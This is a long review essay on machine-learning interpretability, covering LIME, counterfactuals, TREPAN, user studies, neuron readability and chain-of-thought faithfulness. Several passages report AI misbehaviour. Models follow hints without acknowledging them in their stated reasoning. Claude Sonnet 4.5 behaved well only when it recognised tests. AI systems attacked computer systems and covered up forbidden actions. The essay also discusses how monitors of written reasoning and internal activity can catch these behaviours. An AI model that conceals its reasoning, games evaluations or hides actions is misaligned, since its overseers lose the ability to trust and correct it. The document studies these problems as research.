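The linear model with the smallest weighted error is 0.10 + 0.54 × fever + 0.24 × cough, so the doctor learns that the fever counted for a little over twice as much as the cough. The explanation is off by 0.02 for the actual patient and by 0.08 for the version with neither symptom, which has the least weight. It can't match all four outputs because a cough adds 0.30 to the original model's output when there is a fever and only 0.12 when there isn't, and the coefficient of 0.24 is a compromise between the two.

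### Saliency maps, counterfactuals and TREPAN

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. One common method calculates, for each pixel, how much the score for "wolf" would change if that pixel were slightly brighter, and colours the pixel accordingly. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, class such methods as feature attribution, and point out that many of them measure importance against a baseline that someone has to choose, such as an all-black image. According to Ribeiro and colleagues, maps based on small changes are hard to interpret when a network is very confident, because small changes then hardly affect its output and the numbers behind the map are close to zero.

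A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have produced a different result. In an example from Wachter and colleagues, a loan applicant learns that the bank refused her because her income was £30,000, and that it would have offered her a loan at £45,000. A program finds such a change by searching for an altered case x′ that minimises λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′), where f is the model, y′ is the desired output and d is the distance from the real case x. It raises λ until the output is close enough to y′. Wachter and colleagues suggest calculating d by dividing the size of each variable's change by how much that variable usually varies, then adding the results. This tends to produce explanations that alter only a few variables. Anyone with access to the model can check an explanation by entering the altered case.

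An older method, TREPAN, aimed to explain the whole model. In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* described how it learned a decision tree from a trained neural network's classifications. An ordinary tree learner runs short of training cases as the branches divide them up. TREPAN could generate new cases that fitted a branch and use the network to classify them, and it considered at least 1,000 cases before choosing each question. It always extended the tree at the point where the tree and the network disagreed on the most cases. A question could test whether at least two of three conditions were true, and TREPAN stopped at 15 questions.

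Craven and Shavlik measured fidelity, or how closely an explanation matches the model, as the share of test cases on which the tree and the network gave the same answer. They compared the results with those of C4.5, which learned its trees directly from the data.

| Task | Fidelity of TREPAN tree | Network's accuracy | TREPAN tree's accuracy | C4.5 tree's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% |
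| Promoters (a type of DNA sequence) | 85.7% | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 92.4% | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% |
| Votes in Congress | 95.9% | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% |

For protein-coding DNA, TREPAN's trees averaged 10 questions and C4.5's averaged 155. These are good results, but Craven and Shavlik inferred the trees' comprehensibility from their size, without showing them to readers. The fidelity figures also mean that the tree gives a different answer from the network in 4 to 14 percent of cases. Ribeiro and colleagues thought it much more feasible to match a complex model near one case than everywhere, so LIME approximates the model only near the case being explained.

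### The husky and the wolf

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether explanations help people notice a fault by deliberately training a flawed classifier. They trained it to distinguish wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's appearance.

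The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers. Eight answers were right, and the two errors were a husky in snow labeled a wolf and a wolf without snow labeled a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which showed the patches that had most influenced each answer, and answered the questions again. Three evaluators judged whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

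| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations very probably helped, since 13 more students named the cue. But this fault was easy to explain. Snow fills a large part of a photograph, and the ten examples included one mistake of each kind, which was enough for 12 students to suspect snow without any explanation. The experiment also had no control group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some students might have noticed the snow on a second look, or become suspicious when they were asked the same questions again. Later tests have used planted faults that are harder to see.

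### Explanations that don't match the model

Ribeiro and colleagues warn that LIME's linear model may be a poor match, even close to the case, if the output of the model it is explaining changes in a complicated way there. They also give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro". A list of patches can't explain this label because no patch of the picture is responsible for it.

In the flu example, suppose another model outputs 0.90 when a patient has both a fever and a cough, and 0.10 otherwise. With the same weights as before, LIME gives each symptom a coefficient of 0.53. The model ignores each symptom without the other, but these coefficients suggest that either one alone would raise the output. The coefficients also depend on σ, even when the model and the patient stay the same. They are 0.40 if all four versions count equally, and 0.73 if each removal cuts the weight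 to a tenth. Wachter and colleagues found that local models could give widely varying estimates of importance even with a single input variable. Chen and colleagues cite several studies from 2018 and 2019 that found popular explanation methods unstable.

Ribeiro and colleagues reply that LIME can measure how well its linear model fits the altered copies and show this to the user, who would then know to distrust the explanation of the second flu model. They also tested LIME on models whose reasons they knew, which were logistic regressions and decision trees trained to judge product reviews using at most ten words per review. LIME recovered more than 90 percent of the words those models used. This is real evidence of fidelity, but it comes from models simple enough to read without LIME. For a forest of 1,000 trees, there is no list of true reasons to check LIME's explanations against.

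Counterfactuals avoid this problem because the altered case either gets the new result or doesn't, but they can still disagree with each other. One student in Wachter and colleagues' law school data had a grade average of 2.7, an entrance exam score of 18.3 and a predicted grade below the mean. The program searched for the smallest change that would bring the prediction up to the mean. With an unscaled measure of distance, it raised the grade average to an impossible 8.4 and barely changed the exam score. After Wachter and colleagues scaled each variable by its spread, it raised the exam score to 34.1 and the grade average only to 2.9.

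Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals. Two of them may both be true. In the second flu model, for example, the diagnosis would change without the fever, and it would also change without the cough. But a person who receives only one counterfactual cannot know what the others were. A lender who chooses the method also chooses which true reason the applicant hears, and could pick the one least likely to lead to a complaint.

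### From single cases to the whole model

The law school data also show that one explanation may reveal little about a model. Models trained on these data are biased against black students. The counterfactuals for black students exposed this by changing their race to white, but those for white students left race unchanged. A white student could therefore read a correct explanation of her own prediction and find no sign that the model used race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant. They expect statistical analysis of many decisions to detect systematic bias better than explanations of single decisions.

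Ribeiro and colleagues agree that one explanation is not enough to judge a model, but they think a well-chosen set might be. Their extension, SP-LIME, explains a large number of cases, finds the features that matter in many of them, and picks a few cases that together cover as many of those features as possible.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested it with two classifiers that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism. The one that looked better correctly labeled 94.0 percent of held-out posts, but only 57.3 percent of pages from religious and atheist websites. It relied on words that happened to go with one label in the training data, such as "Posting" in message headers, which appeared in 22 percent of the training posts, nearly all of them about atheism. The other classifier, trained after they had removed many such features from the data, scored 88.6 percent on posts and 69.0 percent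 on websites. Online workers with no training in machine learning compared explanations of six posts from each classifier, with up to six words per explanation. The workers were good at picking the classifier that did better on websites, and were better at it when SP-LIME had chosen the posts.

This is stronger evidence than the husky experiment, because anyone who relied on the test scores would have chosen the wrong classifier. It also involved a common fault. If a spurious cue affects 22 percent of cases, six random explanations have about a 77 percent chance of including at least one of them. If it affects 1 percent of cases, the chance is about 6 percent. SP-LIME improves on random choice, but it gives more importance to features that explain many cases, so it may well miss a rare cue.

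Explaining individual results would probably have revealed some of the pneumonia models' faults and missed others. A doctor who asked about an asthmatic patient might have seen asthma listed as a reason for low risk and objected at once. But if a network had learned something equally dangerous about pregnancy, nobody would have found out until someone asked about a pregnant patient.

### A language model's stated reasoning

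Many large language models write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers train "reasoning models" to do this at length. For many people this is now the most familiar kind of explanation for a single result. Unlike LIME's list, a chain of thought comes from the model itself and precedes the answer, so it may be part of how the model reaches the answer. But it may also omit some of what influenced the answer. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it accurately reflects the reasons for the answer.

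The usual test adds a hint to a question. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, told models that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option in a multiple-choice question. They kept the cases in which a model switched to that option and had another model judge whether the chain of thought described the hint's influence. DeepSeek-R1 described it in 59 percent of these cases, Google's Gemini reasoning model in 68 percent and a Qwen reasoning model in 47 percent. The best model without reasoning training did so in 13 percent.

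The models mentioned other hints much less often. When a black square marked the correct option in the worked examples and a possibly wrong one in the real question, the three reasoning models mentioned it 17 to 35 percent of the time. When a user asked "Are you sure?", almost none of the models that changed their answers gave the question as a reason. Some of these omissions may be accurate because the hint didn't cause the change. Chua and Evans found that models also switch answers by chance in 1 to 5 percent of cases, compared with roughly 10 to 30 percent when there is a hint.

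In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a larger test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the wrong answer the hint suggested. Young used two methods to measure how often the chain of thought acknowledged the hint. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The second searched for telltale phrases and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of models.

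| Model | Developer | Acknowledged hint, by Claude's judgment | Acknowledged hint, by phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | DeepSeek | 90% | 98% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | OpenAI | 85% | 95% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | AI2 | 81% | 72% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | StepFun | 75% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 75% | 95% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | MiniMax | 73% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Alibaba | 68% | 99% |
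| ERNIE-4.5-21B | Baidu | 63% | 75% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | NVIDIA | 61% | 67% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | AI2 | 57% | 80% |
| QwQ-32B | Alibaba | 56% | 67% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | ByteDance | 40% | 37% |

Claude judged that the models failed to mention the hint in about 30 percent of cases overall. They acknowledged a hint that claimed to come from a stolen answer key 79.4 percent of the time, but a false reminder that they had given the same answer before only 35.5 percent of the time. Larger models were not clearly more faithful.

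These rates depend heavily on the method. Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh by one measure and first by the other. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested DeepSeek-R1 in 2025 and reported a rate of 39 percent, about half of Young's figure. Young attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgment. It seems safe to conclude that all these models sometimes leave out a decisive influence, but a single percentage for any of them means little unless we know which hints were used and how acknowledgment was judged.

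People who read only the final answer are much less likely to learn that a hint influenced it. Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the chain of thought with the final answer in 10,506 cases where a hint had changed the answer. In 55.4 percent of cases, the chain of thought mentioned the hint and the final answer didn't. Both mentioned it in 32.4 percent, and neither did in 11.8 percent. For GPT-OSS-120B, Young found keywords from the hint in 93 percent of the chains of thought and in none of the final answers. Young suggests that models systematically suppress the acknowledgment. A simpler possibility is that a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning, including the hint. Either way, the reader doesn't learn about the hint from the answer, and some companies show users only a summary of the chain of thought.

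Models also give misleading reasons without artificial hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin and colleagues looked for contradictions, such as a model answering yes to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?", with a plausible argument each time. They found such patterns in up to 13 percent of cases, and far fewer in the leading models. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests explanations by changing the prompt and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as the explanation implies. In some of its examples, the reasoning contains no false statement but still doesn't let a reader predict what the model will do.

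In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava object to how these tests define faithfulness. They argue that a chain of thought has to compress a vast calculation into a few paragraphs, so one that leaves out a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. For some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness. Their argument is a reasonable defence of the chain of thought as a partial account, and it applies equally to LIME's six words, but it is less help to someone looking for a fault. A doctor who wants to know whether a model just repeated a colleague's guess needs the explanation to include that guess, however accurate the rest is.

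A better reason for confidence is that models seem to need the written steps for harder work. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) compares simple hints with complex ones, which a model must work through before using. All eleven models tested sometimes followed a simple hint without mentioning it. They rarely did this with complex hints, except for Qwen3.5-122B, which did so at a rate 17 percentage points above chance. A chain of thought may therefore be a poor guide to simple biases, such as deference to a professor, but a fairly good guide to anything that takes the model several steps.

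This depends on models continuing to do their harder reasoning in text. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it do some of its reasoning outside the usual written sequence. Such a model might be able to work through a complex hint without writing anything down, so researchers would need to repeat the comparison on it before relying on the result.

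## The view that interpretability should supply tests for particular faults

Researchers who hold the views described so far try to make a model or its results understandable, and expect other benefits, such as finding faults, to follow. Another group starts from the particular benefit they want. If a hospital suspects that its model relies on patients' ID numbers, it needs a reliable test for that, and the test doesn't have to make the rest of the model easier to understand.

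### A means to other ends

The philosopher Maya Krishnan gives the general argument in *Against Interpretability* (2020). Like Lipton, she says that "interpretable" and similar words lack a precise meaning. She also argues that, even with precise definitions, people would usually want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination, and there may be other ways to achieve these goals. People who speak of a "black box problem" therefore treat the lack of interpretability as the problem, when interpretability is only one possible solution.

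If a lender is accused of racial discrimination, an auditor can compare refusal rates for applicants with similar finances, or resubmit applications with only the applicant's race changed. Both checks use only the outputs of the lender's model, and they would probably settle the matter faster than a study of its weights.

Krishnan's argument is weaker where nobody can check directly whether the end has been met, as in the pneumonia project, where researchers needed a readable rule to discover that their records were misleading about asthma. The argument is compatible with such cases, since its conclusion is only that responsible use of a model does not always require interpretability.

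Grote makes a similar argument about medicine in *The Allure of Simplicity*. He argues that a model's opacity is a problem to the extent that it may keep us from making sure the model works on new patients or from helping clinicians and machines make good decisions together. We can serve these purposes by explaining the model or by relying on evidence that it performs well, much as doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing how they work.

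### The diagnostic programme

Chen and colleagues turned this attitude into a research programme. They compare interpretability methods to a doctor's instruments. An x-ray can show a broken bone, and a heart monitor can show an irregular rhythm. Each is useful for a well-defined problem, but neither gives the doctor a general understanding of the patient's health. Rudin had objected that explanations of black boxes are just summary statistics. Chen and colleagues accept the description but argue that summary statistics are useful when people know what each one is for.

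Chen and colleagues complain that people mostly don't know this about interpretability methods. Researchers design a method to meet a technical objective, which is a precise question about a model's behaviour, and then advertise the method for something as broad as "debugging" or "trust". Chen and colleagues identify eight technical objectives, made up of four types that each have one version for single results and another for the whole model.

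| Type of method | Question it answers | Typical technical score |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | How much does each feature affect the prediction? | Change in the prediction when someone alters the important features |
| Counterfactual | What low-cost change would produce a chosen prediction? | How often the change works |
| Approximation | What simple model behaves like this one in a given region? | How closely the two agree, or how many cases the simple model covers |
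| Sample importance | Which training examples influenced the prediction? | Success at finding examples that researchers have corrupted |

Users of interpretability methods have a target use case, such as finding out whether a model relies on one particular kind of misleading feature. Researchers can test whether a method helps with this, but they usually can't write the use case as a technical objective for the method to optimise. They therefore have to find out by experiment which technical objectives serve which use cases. Chen and colleagues think models that are readable by design need evaluation too, so the designer of a rule list should specify the question it is meant to answer and show that it helps.

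### The tennis racket

They illustrate the work with a data scientist who wants to debug a model that detects objects in photographs. "Debugging" could mean many things, so the researchers first define the problem by asking what worries her. She suspects that the model reports a tennis racket whenever a photograph contains a person, because most rackets in the training photographs appear with a player. The use case becomes detecting whether the model relies on one object to identify another that usually appears with it. The researchers treat objects that rarely appear together as a separate case, where few photographs contain both and it is harder to tell whether one affects the model's answer about the other.

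The second step is to choose a method, which Chen and colleagues say the team should do only after showing that conventional checks have trouble with the problem. They cite an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people made decisions with an AI system's help. Simply displaying the model's confidence was competitive with dedicated explanations.

Their tennis example omits this condition. The obvious check would be for the data scientist to collect photographs of rackets lying on benches and of people without rackets. If the model found 95 percent of the rackets with players and 40 percent of those without, she would have good evidence for her suspicion without needing an explanation method. Explanations would be worth trying if she couldn't find enough of these photographs, or if the results were ambiguous because rackets on benches also tend to be smaller or half hidden.

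The team in the example then rejects approximation methods, because a simple model of how the output depends on thousands of pixels is unlikely to be accurate or meaningful to a person. It develops a counterfactual method that finds which patches of the image have to change before the model stops reporting a racket, and colours those patches. For comparison, it uses Grad-CAM, an existing method that produces saliency maps.

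Colouring the patches assumes that a change that flips the model's answer shows what matters most to the model, which is how the data scientist will read the picture. This assumption can be wrong. If either the player's arm or the racket's handle is enough for the model to give its answer, for instance, removing only one won't change the answer. Chen and colleagues say researchers often reuse methods in this way without noticing that they are now asking a different question.

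The third step is evaluation, which has two parts that people often confuse. A faithfulness test checks whether the explanation meets its technical objective, for example whether the coloured patches flip the answer. A usefulness test checks whether the explanation helps with the target use case. Faithfulness is easier to test, but people can easily read too much into the results, because a method naturally does well on a score close to the one it optimises.

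Chen and colleagues suggest first testing usefulness by simulation. The team trains some models on data in which players and rackets nearly always appear together and others on data in which they don't, and checks which models have learned to rely on players. It then measures how much of each explanation falls on the player. If the average is 60 percent for models that rely on players and 20 percent for the rest, the explanations separate the two groups well. If the averages are 60 and 55 percent, the explanations are nearly useless for this purpose, even if they are all faithful. Finally, the team gives data scientists the explanations from both methods and scores how well they pick out the faulty models.

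The example is hypothetical, so it doesn't show that either method would pass, but it is useful because it describes a test that a method could fail. The claim that Grad-CAM helps data scientists detect a model's reliance on tennis players is easier to refute than the claim that saliency maps "help with debugging".

### Watching a network train

This approach suits training faults because the expert starts with a definite problem. Liu and colleagues describe CNNVis, a tool that members of their group built for convolutional neural networks, which were then the usual type for images. An expert might use it when the network's error stops falling early in training or settles too high.

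Earlier tools drew a network as a diagram of units and connections, which became unreadable beyond a few dozen units. CNNVis handles thousands of neurons and millions of connections by grouping similar layers and similar neurons, displaying one representative of each group, and bundling the connections between each pair of groups. For each group of neurons, an expert can see which image features the neurons have learned and which classes of image activate them. The tool also shows how much the weights in each layer are changing relative to their size. An expert looking for a fault can start, for example, with a layer whose weights hardly change, because that layer is learning very little.

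Liu and colleagues report that this helps experts debug failed training and find ways to stop it getting stuck. They also note that CNNVis displays only one snapshot of the network, which is often not enough to explain why training went wrong. A network that has stopped improving may look the same whether it never learned a feature or learned it and lost it. Following the whole training process would require choosing a few informative snapshots from a very large number and automatically detecting when something unusual had happened.

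CNNVis only partly fits the diagnostic programme. Its purpose is narrow, and it has a clear measure of success, which is whether the next training run improves. But it gives a general overview rather than a test for a particular fault, so the expert has to search that overview for the cause.

### Two laboratories change course

The same argument has since divided researchers who study large language models. Their field, mechanistic interpretability, began with the much larger goal of working out from a network's weights which algorithms it runs, as a programmer might reconstruct readable source code from a compiled program. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues) that it had largely given up this "ambitious reverse-engineering" in favor of solving specific problems that matter for making advanced AI safe.

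Their main reason is that researchers in this field can easily fool themselves. Their example is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a very long list. The team spent much of 2024 improving these tools, and judged them by how accurately they reproduced the activity and how few features they used. The scores improved, but nobody knew how much a given score mattered. The team learned more when it tested the tools on a task. It had predicted that a classifier built from these readable features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary one, but the prediction was mostly wrong.

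The team now ties its projects to a proxy task, an objective test whose result would convince the researchers that they had made progress on the real goal. It also recommends "method minimalism", which means starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting the model or reading its chain of thought, and designing new ones only when those have failed. This advice restates Chen and colleagues' condition for the people who invent the methods.

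Their example to follow is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's usual safety tests, the model's rate of bad behaviour fell to zero because it had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. Anthropic's interpretability researchers found a pattern in the network's activity associated with recognising tests. When they subtracted that pattern while the model ran and repeated the tests, the rate rose to about 8 percent. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, emphasises that this simple intervention worked better than more complex methods. The researchers could use it without knowing how the model recognised a test.

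Nanda and colleagues say that reverse-engineering still looks far out of reach and that incomplete understanding has already produced useful results. They don't say that reverse-engineering is useless or that everyone should stop working on it.

A year later Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to mainly try to explain fully how networks work, by breaking them into readable components and describing how these interact. It now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

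Lindsey's reasons concern urgency more than self-deception. One is that reading what a model writes may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Monitors that inspect internal activity could catch problems that the written reasoning doesn't show. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why. The team also wants to predict how training will affect a model's behaviour. Fully explaining a network's mechanisms has proved difficult, but Anthropic already runs monitors that include tools for translating internal activity into text. The team doesn't consider these tools reliable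 enough to be the main defence.

Some of this work looks for the cause of a known event rather than testing for a named fault. An investigator might ask why a model covered up an action, much as an expert using CNNVis starts with a known event and looks for its cause. Both laboratories now judge the research by whether it solves the problem rather than by how much of the network it explains.

### The case that networks are readable after all

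Part of the argument for narrower aims is that full understanding is too hard. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire challenged this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Many researchers had given up on reading individual neurons, the units in a network's middle layers, because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. A famous neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same ones. If so, a neuron's mixture of concepts is largely arbitrary, and researchers have to separate the concepts with a tool such as a sparse autoencoder before they can interpret the network.

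Cammarata, who helped find the original evidence for superposition, now thinks the field misread it. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports his claim that the cat-and-car neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share. He also retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements in network design. In the new version, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

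For language models, he relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. He counts the positive and negative directions of a neuron's activity, called poles, separately. About 90 percent of poles have one main job, another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. A neuron's history explains many of the odd mixtures. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

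He warns against relying on the 90 percent figure, which depends on how much weak activity one includes and on what counts as one thing. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which could be counted as one thing or three.

The follow-up paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), uses tests that depend less on such judgments. It studies a larger Qwen model that sends each piece of text through a few of many specialised subnetworks. Switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in these subnetworks raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 percent. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of individual neurons. Using a description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, since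 a passage about ships, for example, looks little like an average web page. A harder test replaced a neuron's strong activity with a simulation based only on its description. This repaired 73 percent as much of the damage from switching the neuron off as the best possible simulation could have. The paper acknowledges that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), working at Anthropic, reported similar evidence in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model responds to two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and adds "John" to the output in both cases. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled.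 This result is narrower than Cammarata's, because a neuron could still contribute unrelated concepts at different times. They also found that the model stores a typical fact across many neurons, though most of these neurons are related to the fact.

Critics in the same news report doubt how much follows from this. Chris Potts of Stanford calls Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of a leading model's inner workings. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 percent are less contradictory than they look, because researchers can know what individual neurons represent without understanding how the network uses them together. In Lipton's terms, readable neurons would make a network decomposable, but nobody could simulate it. The unexplained remainder is also large, since 2 to 4 percent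 of the poles in a model with a million neurons is 40,000 to 80,000 poles.

This problem is worse in larger models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the switching-off test on 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needed for each word or part of a word fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the total number of neurons rose about twentyfold. A larger model may therefore be cleaner by percentage and still leave far more neurons to examine.

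Readable descriptions may also be too easy to produce. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) report in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several popular interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard brain-scan analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. They propose testing each explanation against definite alternatives. Tigges and colleagues' simulations are a step in this direction, because a description that merely sounded right would be unlikely to repair much damage.

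If Cammarata is right, reading a network will take fewer resources than the two laboratories assumed, but people will still need evidence that it helps. Shone and Dunlap tested practical uses of neurons in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026). Neurons that they chose by reading generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A team that already had labelled examples and wanted only a detector would do better with a classifier. But the neurons needed no labelled examples, and they also helped an auditor find behaviour that other researchers had hidden in a model.

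### Faults nobody has named

The most serious objection to the diagnostic programme is that a test for a named fault finds only that fault. In the pneumonia project, nobody would have thought to test for the asthma pattern before seeing the rule. The founders of mechanistic interpretability worried about unforeseen faults of this kind in language models. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes their hope of explaining known safety problems, "identifying new ones", and perhaps anticipating problems in models that don't exist yet.

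Running many more tests is a partial answer at best. Suppose an auditor lists 100 possible faults and has a test for each that gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time. A model with none of these faults will set off about five alarms on average, and if the tests are independent, it has less than a 1 percent chance of setting off none. The dead salmon's apparent emotions came from this kind of mistake, since the analysts had checked many points in the brain without correcting for the number of checks. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real faults, and the tests still cover only the faults the auditor thought of.

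Defenders can reply that reading a model doesn't reliably find faults that no one has named either, since the pneumonia researchers apparently overlooked at least two. Even a complete set of neuron descriptions wouldn't cover everything, because people base each description on the passages in some collection of text that activate the neuron, and a model may behave badly in a situation unlike anything in that collection.

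A better reply is that the programme leaves room for exploration. Nanda and colleagues also recommend curiosity-driven work, as long as researchers limit their time on it and check their findings with a proxy task. They still regard sparse autoencoders as useful for discovering things nobody expected, despite the poor results on set tasks. On this view, researchers form suspicions through open-ended reading, then use specific tests to confirm or dismiss them. For example, the asthma rule could have led researchers to test the neural network directly.

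Tools for this kind of reading now exist for language models. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe another's internal activity in words and a second to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. A better reconstruction means the description must contain more information about the activity. Researchers don't have to specify in advance what to look for. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention this in its output.

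The training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly require the descriptions to be true. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, yogesh objects that the model writing them can invent the thoughts one is trying to monitor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their findings with independent methods, combining reading with testing as proposed in the reply. But this is only modest evidence about unnamed faults, because Anthropic had found the same problem in Claude Sonnet 4.5 the year before, so the auditors of Opus 4.6 knew a model might have it.

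## Does understanding a model help people find its faults?

Rudin, who argues for readable models, and Ribeiro and colleagues, who argue for explaining results, both assume that people who can see how a model works will notice when it works badly. Researchers have tested this by giving people models with known faults. Explanations helped in some of these experiments, mostly when people already suspected the fault or could test their suspicions on the model. In others they made little difference, and sometimes people did worse when they were shown more information. The controlled studies of 2025 and 2026 are mostly consistent with these mixed results, and they add a reason to doubt that the approach behind one of the best-known successes works in general.

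### Pricing apartments

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) is the largest test, and it concerns small, readable models. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the selling prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a linear model, which adds a fixed amount for each unit of each feature.

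The first experiment divided 1,250 participants into five groups. Four groups had a model that used either two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. They saw either the model's weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, or only its predictions. The fifth group had no model. All versions of the model gave the same predictions for all but one of the apartments, so differences in people's answers should come from how the researchers presented the model.

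For each of 12 apartments, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. The last two apartments were unusual. One, invented by the researchers, had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model adds $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms even though there is only one bedroom, so its price is far too high. Participants who noticed this should have given a much lower estimate.

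People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions (p < 0.001). But on ordinary apartments, they didn't follow the model more closely than other participants did, though doing so would have made their estimates more accurate. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw the weights stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who saw only predictions (p = 0.003). A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave much the same results.

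Success at guessing the model's predictions did not carry over to noticing its mistakes because a person guesses a prediction by doing the model's arithmetic. Someone who does it correctly for the three-bathroom apartment arrives at the model's wrong price, much as a perfect reader of the incomplete grandparent program reproduces its gap. Noticing the mistake requires asking what a buyer would pay for the apartment, and a person can do the arithmetic without asking that. People who couldn't see the weights seem to have thought more about the apartment. They guessed that the model would predict a lower price than it did, apparently because they assumed it would account for the odd layout.

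The researchers had two explanations for why showing the weights did harm. One was anchoring. Participants could still see their guess at the model's prediction when they set their own price, so those who had simulated the model well had a bad number in front of them. The other was information overload, with the weights drawing attention away from the apartment.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw any model, and the harm disappeared. The fourth, with 800 people, removed that source of anchoring by leaving out the guessing stage, and the harm came back. Some of these participants also saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Their estimates improved, and seeing the weights no longer made a significant difference. Overload is therefore the better-supported explanation, although anchoring may also have contributed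 in the earlier experiments.

The participants were lay people using one kind of model on one subject, and the fault affected only a few strange cases. They were also asked to price apartments, not to find faults. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues point out that they themselves found the fault by reading the weights, which showed that the model put too much value on bathrooms. They designed the three-bathroom apartment to exploit this, which would have been harder with a black box. Seeing the weights distracted the participants from pricing apartments, but it helped the researchers find a case the model would get wrong. Rudin's engineers were also looking for faults when they read their models and found errors in New York's electrical data.

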